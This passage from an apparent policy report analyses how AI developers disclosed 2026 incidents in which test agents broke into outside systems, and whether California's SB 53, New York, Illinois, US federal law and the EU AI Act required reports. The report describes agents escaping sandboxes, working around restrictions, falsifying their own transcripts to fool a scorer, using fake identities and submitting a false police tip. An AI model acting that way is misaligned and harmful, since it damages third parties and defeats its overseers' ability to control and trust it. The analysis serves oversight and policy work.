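After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs from training and evaluation and found another case. By 12 August the team had recorded that in June an agent had broken into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), whose timeline is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

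Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it hacked into Services Australia's Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's statement, counts four Australian government systems that the agent reached in June.

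OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at least 29 days after its team recorded the incident. Press accounts often give the total delay between the breach and the notice as 84 days, because the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used the US date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the notice, 10 September. The delay is 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

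The form of the notice also slowed the response. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public reports of security weaknesses about a "security vulnerability". Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September, nearly 36 hours after it arrived, and treated it as an ordinary tip about a security weakness. They spent the next working days confirming that the weakness existed, and a senior manager told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it for nine days. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for further details until 22 September. The Guardian also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the acting prime minister earlier that month without mentioning the breach.

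The Australian government made the case public on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Its staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. Prime Minister Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

Meanwhile, OpenAI had published its long technical report on the Hugging Face attack, two weeks after its team had recorded the Medicare breach. The report's table of key events runs from April to 20 July and has no entry for the Australian portal. There could be an innocent reason for this, since the report was about a different attack. But a reader in late August who took it as a full account of what OpenAI's agents had done to outsiders that summer would have been wrong, and OpenAI was in a position to know that.

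OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". It said it had delayed because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account when its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, and calls the intrusion the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers and conceded that the company had mishandled the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI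 sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed both sides' conduct. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes OpenAI's engagement since the first email as constructive but judges the timeliness and method of that first disclosure "inadequate". It also criticises the government, whose procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident, so officials did not consider the wider implications early. After Australia publicised the breach, OpenAI gave an account to a parliament and received a formal judgement from a government, which is more than happened in most of the other cases.

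### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. eNCA's *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found that three versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, which Anthropic did not name. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

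The Nightly's *Anthropic's Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* quotes a July statement in which Anthropic attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding about the tests and stressed that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' own behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what their developer intended. It found that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the first would have thought the episode was just a setup error. Quick first reports will often have this weakness, which is a reason to require a second one.

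The UK AI Security Institute, rather than a company, was the first to disclose the case that came in between. In early August it reported that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet during its tests. One agent had used fake identities, and the institute did not at first say which model it ran on. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI worked out that it was probably Anthropic's, because the episode matched neither of the two cases OpenAI had acknowledged, AAP reported. Anthropic's later assessment of the incident concerned Claude Mythos 5.

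In this case the developer lacked information, because the institute had run the tests and held the records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was looking forward to learning more from the institute. The institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. A rule that places the whole duty to report on the developer would work badly in such a case. The institute deserves some credit for reporting a failure of its own containment, though it had less to lose commercially than a company would.

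On 9 October, Anthropic published another set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The cases included the visa application form and a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, which helped keep its impact low. A false lead in a murder inquiry could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. The Business Times reported in October, in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

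### Meta and Google

Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. Google's case became public in September, when The Indian Express described Gemini's entry into three companies' systems as the first known breakout by Google's AI. Google confirmed the intrusions.

Observers disagree about whether the models or the companies deserve more of the attention. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, notes that critics of the industry attribute many of the incidents to lapses in the companies' security. The Hugging Face case offers some support for that view, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in May and let an evaluation continue after an alert in June.

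### How long outsiders waited

The delays differ greatly, even within one company. The Australian dates below are in local time.

| Case | When it happened | When the company detected it | When it told the victim | When the public heard, and from whom | Event to notice | Event to publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI's statement |
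| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the press report | Not disclosed at the time | Early September, from Reuters | Unknown | At least several weeks |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government | 83 days | 97 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | About two months later | About two months later | 9 October, from Anthropic | About two months | 70 to 100 days |

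OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face intrusion and one more to tell the victim. In the Medicare case, it took up to 54 days to detect the breach and then at least another 29 to email the agency. Better monitoring could have led to faster detection in both cases. But OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days, since it already knew which agency the agent had entered and could have sent a short warning while it continued investigating.

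The size of the victim's security team also seems to have mattered. Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the intrusion without help. Services Australia didn't notice its own until the email arrived, so if OpenAI had stayed silent, the public might never have learned of the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. The public might also never have learned of the false tip, which looked to the police like ordinary spam.

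The known cases are probably an undercount, and nobody can estimate well by how much. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only after a scandal prompted it to search stored records, and Anthropic's first three cases also came from a review of past runs. A developer that kept fewer records, or did not search them, would have had nothing to disclose.

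## What US law requires companies to report

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only US statute in force that specifically required frontier developers to report AI incidents. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that start in 2027, and Congress had passed none. California's emergency officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. They were clearly right about three of the law's four categories of incident. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, and the evidence on it grew stronger after the officials first gave their view.

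### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months of continuous running to reach that number. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run.

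The Act calls these companies frontier developers. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a frontier model before it earned much would therefore have to report an incident, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

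### What counts as an incident

A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), or tampering with them or copying them out, if death or bodily injury results
2. harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk" materialises
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
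4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. The last category covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

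These conditions leave out events that most people would expect a government to hear about. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft unless someone was injured as a result. The Act does not define "loss of control", but an escape that injures nobody falls outside that reporting category however the term is defined. Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They point out that a law limited to deaths and huge losses mostly produces reports of events that the government and the public would know about anyway.

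The bill was broader until a few days before its passage. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that the bill's author had accepted "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped. The amended text was six days old when the committee met, and according to the analysis, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

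At least one change to the bill went against the industry. In the summer of 2025, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths, and the final Act lowered that number to 50. But the Act's limit to actual harm mattered far more for the incidents of 2026, because a law that covered loss of control without injury would probably have applied to several of them.

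The part of the Act that protects whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition. It also includes theft of weights that causes loss of property, and it covers models below the computing threshold. This definition helps determine which employees the Act protects, namely those whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, but it does not add to what the company must report.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

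A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour duty applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, which makes it weaker than it looks. Suppose an escaped agent is interfering with equipment in a hospital. If nobody has been injured yet, this is not a reportable loss of control. The developer has no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until the agent injures a patient, unless the deception category applies or the damage has passed $1 billion. Other law might require a warning, and most companies would surely give one, but an emergency deadline that usually starts after the first injury is badly designed.

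The report can be brief. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may add information later, but the Act does not require it to do so or to tell the victim. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company like Hugging Face could file its own account. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

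Outsiders will see very little of what companies report, because the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, on the ground that they could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks such as the loss of trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it may be hard to keep them anonymous without leaving out most of the useful detail. If officials keep to their view of the threshold, the first annual report need not mention the Hugging Face attack.

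Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The state could in principle learn from these summaries about escapes that are not reportable incidents. But the summaries are confidential too, and the clause that lets officials pass on incident reports does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind in state laws, because assessments of unreleased models may be the best source of information that bears on national security.

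A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even the smallest company that can face the penalty, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in more than $1 million a day. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and demands for documents, which may deter a large company more than the fine. SB 53 requires the emergency office to read the reports companies send but gives it no power to demand records or question staff, so it depends on companies to report. California's system therefore shares part of the weakness of the imaginary country with exact forms and an idle office.

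### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The attack does not fall under any category that requires physical injury or catastrophic harm. No deaths or bodily injuries have been reported, which rules out the categories for weight theft and loss of control, even if the agents were out of control in the ordinary sense. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm, although the agents' conduct resembles what the Act describes as a source of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

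Arnold and Llerena examined the remaining category, deception, in July 2026 and found it uncertain whether each of its conditions was met. Public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the agents may simply have been using every available means to complete a task.

The case for deception became much stronger when METR and Redwood Research investigators found that agents had falsified entries in some of their own transcripts. Faking a log is deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI could reply that the false entries were meant to fool an automated scorer, which is different from subverting a developer's monitoring. This reply is not very convincing, because people at the company rely on the same transcripts to find out what its agents have done. A better defence is that the known falsifications were small experiments and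 easy to spot, so they may not have subverted anything. The escape itself did defeat one of OpenAI's controls, but the Act covers only deception, and the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, not by deceiving anyone.

The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers sometimes set up tests that give a model an opportunity and a reason to lie, for example by letting it switch off a monitor and then asking what it did. Without this exception, a developer might have to report deception in such a test as an incident, which would discourage useful research.

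Sources disagree about how far the exception extends. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reads it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI's test was meant to draw out hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and the legislature could have ended the phrase at "evaluation" if it had wanted to exempt every evaluation. The broad reading would also exempt much of the work in which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

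Even the narrow reading of the exception leaves a gap. Suppose a developer runs a test designed to make a model deceive its monitors, and the model uses that deception to leave the sandbox and enter a third party's server. The developer could argue that all of this happened in the context of the test. The wording partly supports that argument, although the exception makes little sense once the test reaches someone else's systems.

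The hardest condition to satisfy is that the deception occurred "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act does not specify a baseline for the increase. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack qualifies. They argue that most improvements in AI capability raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that an incident with little financial loss and no injuries is far from mass casualties. There is a reasonable argument that the attack does qualify, though a court could easily reject it. Hundreds of agents that their developer had meant to isolate from one another worked together against an outside company, and staff did not stop the evaluation after earlier alerts. Under the Act, evading a developer's control is one way a catastrophe can happen, so an incident that causes little damage itself can still show that this kind of catastrophe is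 more likely than people had thought.

Officials took the narrower view. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the site that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That fairly describes a law written to address catastrophes, and the lack of injuries or huge losses largely explains Snow's conclusion. But Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the evidence of falsified transcripts, which is the most relevant to the deception category, was not yet public.

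OpenAI itself had not settled the question by then. According to CalMatters' transcript of the same hearing, OpenAI's witness, a cybersecurity specialist, could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident until the company had finished investigating. If the 15-day period had started when OpenAI identified its own models as the probable attackers, it would have ended on 4 August, six days before the hearing.

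The company might answer that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it knew that the event was one. On that reading, an uncertain definition delays the start of the deadline, and a company that never reaches a conclusion never has to report. A court might well refuse to allow this delay, but the Act does not rule it out. The 15-day limit is precise, but whether a report is ever due depends largely on the vague trigger for that limit.

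According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, so it did not necessarily hide the Hugging Face attack from them. But outsiders can't easily tell how the reporting system is working in general. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

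Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later. By that measure, the reporting threshold failed its first serious test, because the attack was the kind of evidence a legislature would want. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the Act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Act does not require it to do the same for the definition of a critical safety incident.

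California has started to reconsider that definition anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection scheduled its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for 27 October. Three weeks later, the Governor announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). By then, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

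### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, follow the same basic approach as California's law. Both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. A company with a good argument for not reporting an incident like the Hugging Face attack in California would therefore have the same argument in the other two states.

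New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the act's reporting deadline as 72 hours, which is much shorter than California's. At the signing, Hochul announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The difference in deadlines could matter a great deal if the definition of a reportable incident were wider. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found the takeover of an internal software service. If that takeover had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's 15-day limit would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Under the current definition, neither deadline would have applied,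 because the takeover was inside OpenAI's own network, injured nobody and did not clearly meet the conditions for deception.

Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 requires outside audits. According to CSIS, the New York and California legislatures both considered independent evaluation but dropped it before their bills became law. Audits may improve incident reporting more than a shorter deadline would, because an auditor with access to a developer's records might find an event the company had decided not to report, and could ask why. Much will depend on whether the auditor's task includes looking for such events. CSIS lists New York's RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks it examined without whistleblower protections, so an employee there who knows about an unreported incident has less protection under the state's AI law than one in California.

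Some defend the modest scope of the three laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This speed of change is a good reason to avoid writing technical methods of containment into law, but a weaker reason to keep the reporting duty narrow, because a government trying to keep up needs to hear about surprising events while they are still minor.

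### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting their own rules for AI development. CSIS traces the effort from mid-2025, when Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended steering federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override existing and future state laws.

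Congress has not passed such a law, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. A court could strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until a court or Congress acts, developers have to comply with SB 53 and will probably have to comply with the New York and Illinois laws from January.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. It also lets California's emergency office approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and failing to meet them would count as a violation of California law. Approved federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose to follow it, even if the guidance was otherwise voluntary.

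### Federal securities law and state data-breach laws

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test, any federal duty to disclose it would have to come from a law written for another purpose.

One such duty comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The duty does not apply to a company without publicly traded securities.

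Public companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, do have to follow the SEC's rule, but it suits containment failures poorly. It covers threats to the company's own systems and information, whereas an agent that breaks into a small firm's server mostly endangers the small firm. The incident must also be material to the company. If a company with $200 billion in annual revenue spends $5 million on investigating the break-in and compensating the victim, that is 0.0025% of its revenue. Investors might still care if the episode threatened the company's reputation or an important product, but the company would make that judgement first. The four days run from the finding of materiality, so a company that detects a break-in on Monday may owe no disclosure that Friday if it is still assessing the effects, although the SEC does not allow it to drag out the assessment.

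All 50 states also have data breach laws, and federal laws cover some industries, such as healthcare and finance. These laws require organisations to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. They could apply if an AI agent stole people's medical or financial details.

However, many containment failures involve no personal information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face downloaded private code, and taking code does not normally trigger a breach law unless the code contains protected personal data. The false tip to the Philadelphia police exposed nobody's records. Breach laws also generally require the organisation that owns the exposed data to notify people. When an AI agent breaks in unnoticed, that organisation may not know about the break-in, while the developer that does know may have no duty under these laws to notify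 anyone. This arrangement is least helpful to victims with small security teams, who would benefit most from a warning.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more flexible power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella note that it could pursue a company for concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This gives companies a reason to be truthful about incidents they discuss in public, but it does not create a system for reporting incidents. A company that has made no relevant claims also faces less risk of FTC action.

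### The White House's demand

In October 2026, the White House task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. This demand can bind private companies only if the government has the legal power to enforce it, usually from a statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require certain things of industry. The order made companies report on training runs above 10^26 operations and on the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

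Without such a power, a company would not break the law merely by ignoring the task force. The demand may still influence frontier developers, because they want federal contracts and good relations with the officials who could restrict their products. The government could also require reporting in its contracts, which would bind the companies that signed them. If a developer publicly promised to disclose every incident immediately and then kept one secret, the FTC would have a plausible deception case against it.

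## What EU law requires companies to report

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act required it to. The Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents, and only one could have covered the containment failures of 2026. Unlike California's law, the Act sets no numerical threshold for harm, but its definition of a serious incident is vague, and it exempts much of the testing that companies do before releasing a model.

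### The duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 73, a company that provides such a system in the EU must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires a report as soon as the company establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an unlawful practice that harms people across several member states.

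Because the reporting deadlines are fixed, a company cannot delay its report until a long investigation is finished. If it lacks some of the facts, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate the incident. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

Companies do not yet have to follow Article 73. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported that month. Even without the delay, Article 73 would almost certainly not have covered the 2026 incidents, because an agent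 in a company's internal hacking test is not a high-risk system on the EU market.

### The duty for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and could cause serious harm across the EU. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

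The article does not set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. It also makes the information confidential, so the public is likely to learn as little from European reports as from Californian ones.

### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

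1. a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
2. serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that destroyed €5 million of equipment might well cause "serious harm to property", although the damage would be far below SB 53's threshold. The definition also includes harm caused "indirectly", so it could cover an agent that disables a hospital's computers, if a patient then suffers serious harm because doctors cannot see test results.

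The Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) clarifies them slightly. It treats an incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes actual harm, and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard". On that reading, an escape that a company stops before it causes harm is not a serious incident.

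To judge whether property damage is serious, the European Commission's draft guidance considers factors such as the significance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). For fundamental rights, it counts only significant interference on a large scale, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. The draft covers high-risk systems and not general-purpose models, but it is a useful clue to what must be reported for those models because both reporting duties use the same definition of a serious incident.

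### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 sets no reporting deadlines, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, does. Its time limits for a first report, listed in the law firm act legal's summary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, are close to those in Article 73.

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, most capable models |
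|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

For containment failures, the five-day limit matters most. The Code's examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, neither of which appears in Article 3(49). If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own models as the probable attackers, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, ten days earlier than under California's limit.

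The first report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

Companies may report that they do not yet know some details. They must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Companies must keep the documents for at least five years.

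Staged reports would suit a case like Anthropic's, where the company's first explanation was incomplete. The Commission has published a template for these reports, but act legal points out that it lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, updated or final.

Signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring sources such as press reports and incident databases, and must give users and third parties a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A wiki editor who suspected that an AI agent was making strange edits could therefore report it, but only if the editor could guess which company to contact.

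The Code uses near misses mainly for a company's own risk management. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three uses: near misses can require a company to reassess its safety framework, they can be grounds for updating its report on a model, and they help it identify risks. The AI Act does not mention near misses. A company does not have to report each one to the AI Office, but a serious incident report must include any pattern of near misses that the company can reasonably connect to the incident. The alerts that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June and 5 July would be an obvious candidate for such a pattern.

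The Code also states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting. It is weaker than a safe harbour, because it does not rule out the Commission using a report as evidence or imposing a fine.

### What binds a company that signs

A company can break the Code without breaking the AI Act. Signatories can use the Code as evidence of compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that relies on neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. A non-signatory can therefore take longer than five days, but it would have to explain why its deadline was adequate.

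*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. If either company filed a report late, it could hardly cite the Code as proof that it had reported without undue delay. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

It is less clear whether the Code can extend the legal duty to an event outside the Act's definition. Suppose an agent breaks into a company and copies some code, but causes none of the four kinds of harm in that definition. A signatory that didn't report this would break its commitment under the Code but might not break the law. The Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so the signatory would be legally required to report the breach if the courts agreed with them. But a court could decide that the Commission had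 added a kind of harm that the Act doesn't include.

### Did the Hugging Face attack cause the right kind of harm?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article to support their claim that the definition arguably would not cover the attack.

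The attack does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of harm. Nobody died, and no injuries were reported. Even if Hugging Face's platform counts as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful, the disruption was not irreversible, because the company shut the agents out and recovered. Serious harm to property is more plausible, since the agents took over servers and downloaded private code. But Hugging Face kept its copies of the code, and the cost of investigating and cleaning up is not obviously harm to property.

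The fundamental-rights category would be relevant if the agents had exposed a lot of personal data. EU data protection law separately requires such a breach to be reported, usually within 72 hours. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that this duty applies even without a human attacker. As with US breach laws, though, the duty normally falls on the organisation that holds the data, not on the developer.

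The argument that OpenAI had a legal duty to report therefore depends heavily on the Commission's view that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. That view serves a sensible purpose, because a regulator of these models would want to know about an attack on another company's servers, but the text of Article 3(49) supports it less clearly.

### Does the Act reach a model under test?

Even if the harm was serious enough, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to the test. One version of this argument relies on the words "AI system" in the definition of a serious incident. Article 55 is about models, and a model is only one component of a system, so perhaps a serious incident requires a finished system in use.

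The wording gives this version little support. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent, which combines a model with software and tools, fits that definition both during testing and afterwards. The Commission's draft guidance also refers to harm from the "development or use" of a system.

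OpenAI's better argument is the Act's exemption for research. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* page, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models still in research or prototyping. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, argues that there was no clear channel for reporting the attack to the AI Office because the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. It calls this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

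There are four possible replies, and they differ a good deal in strength.

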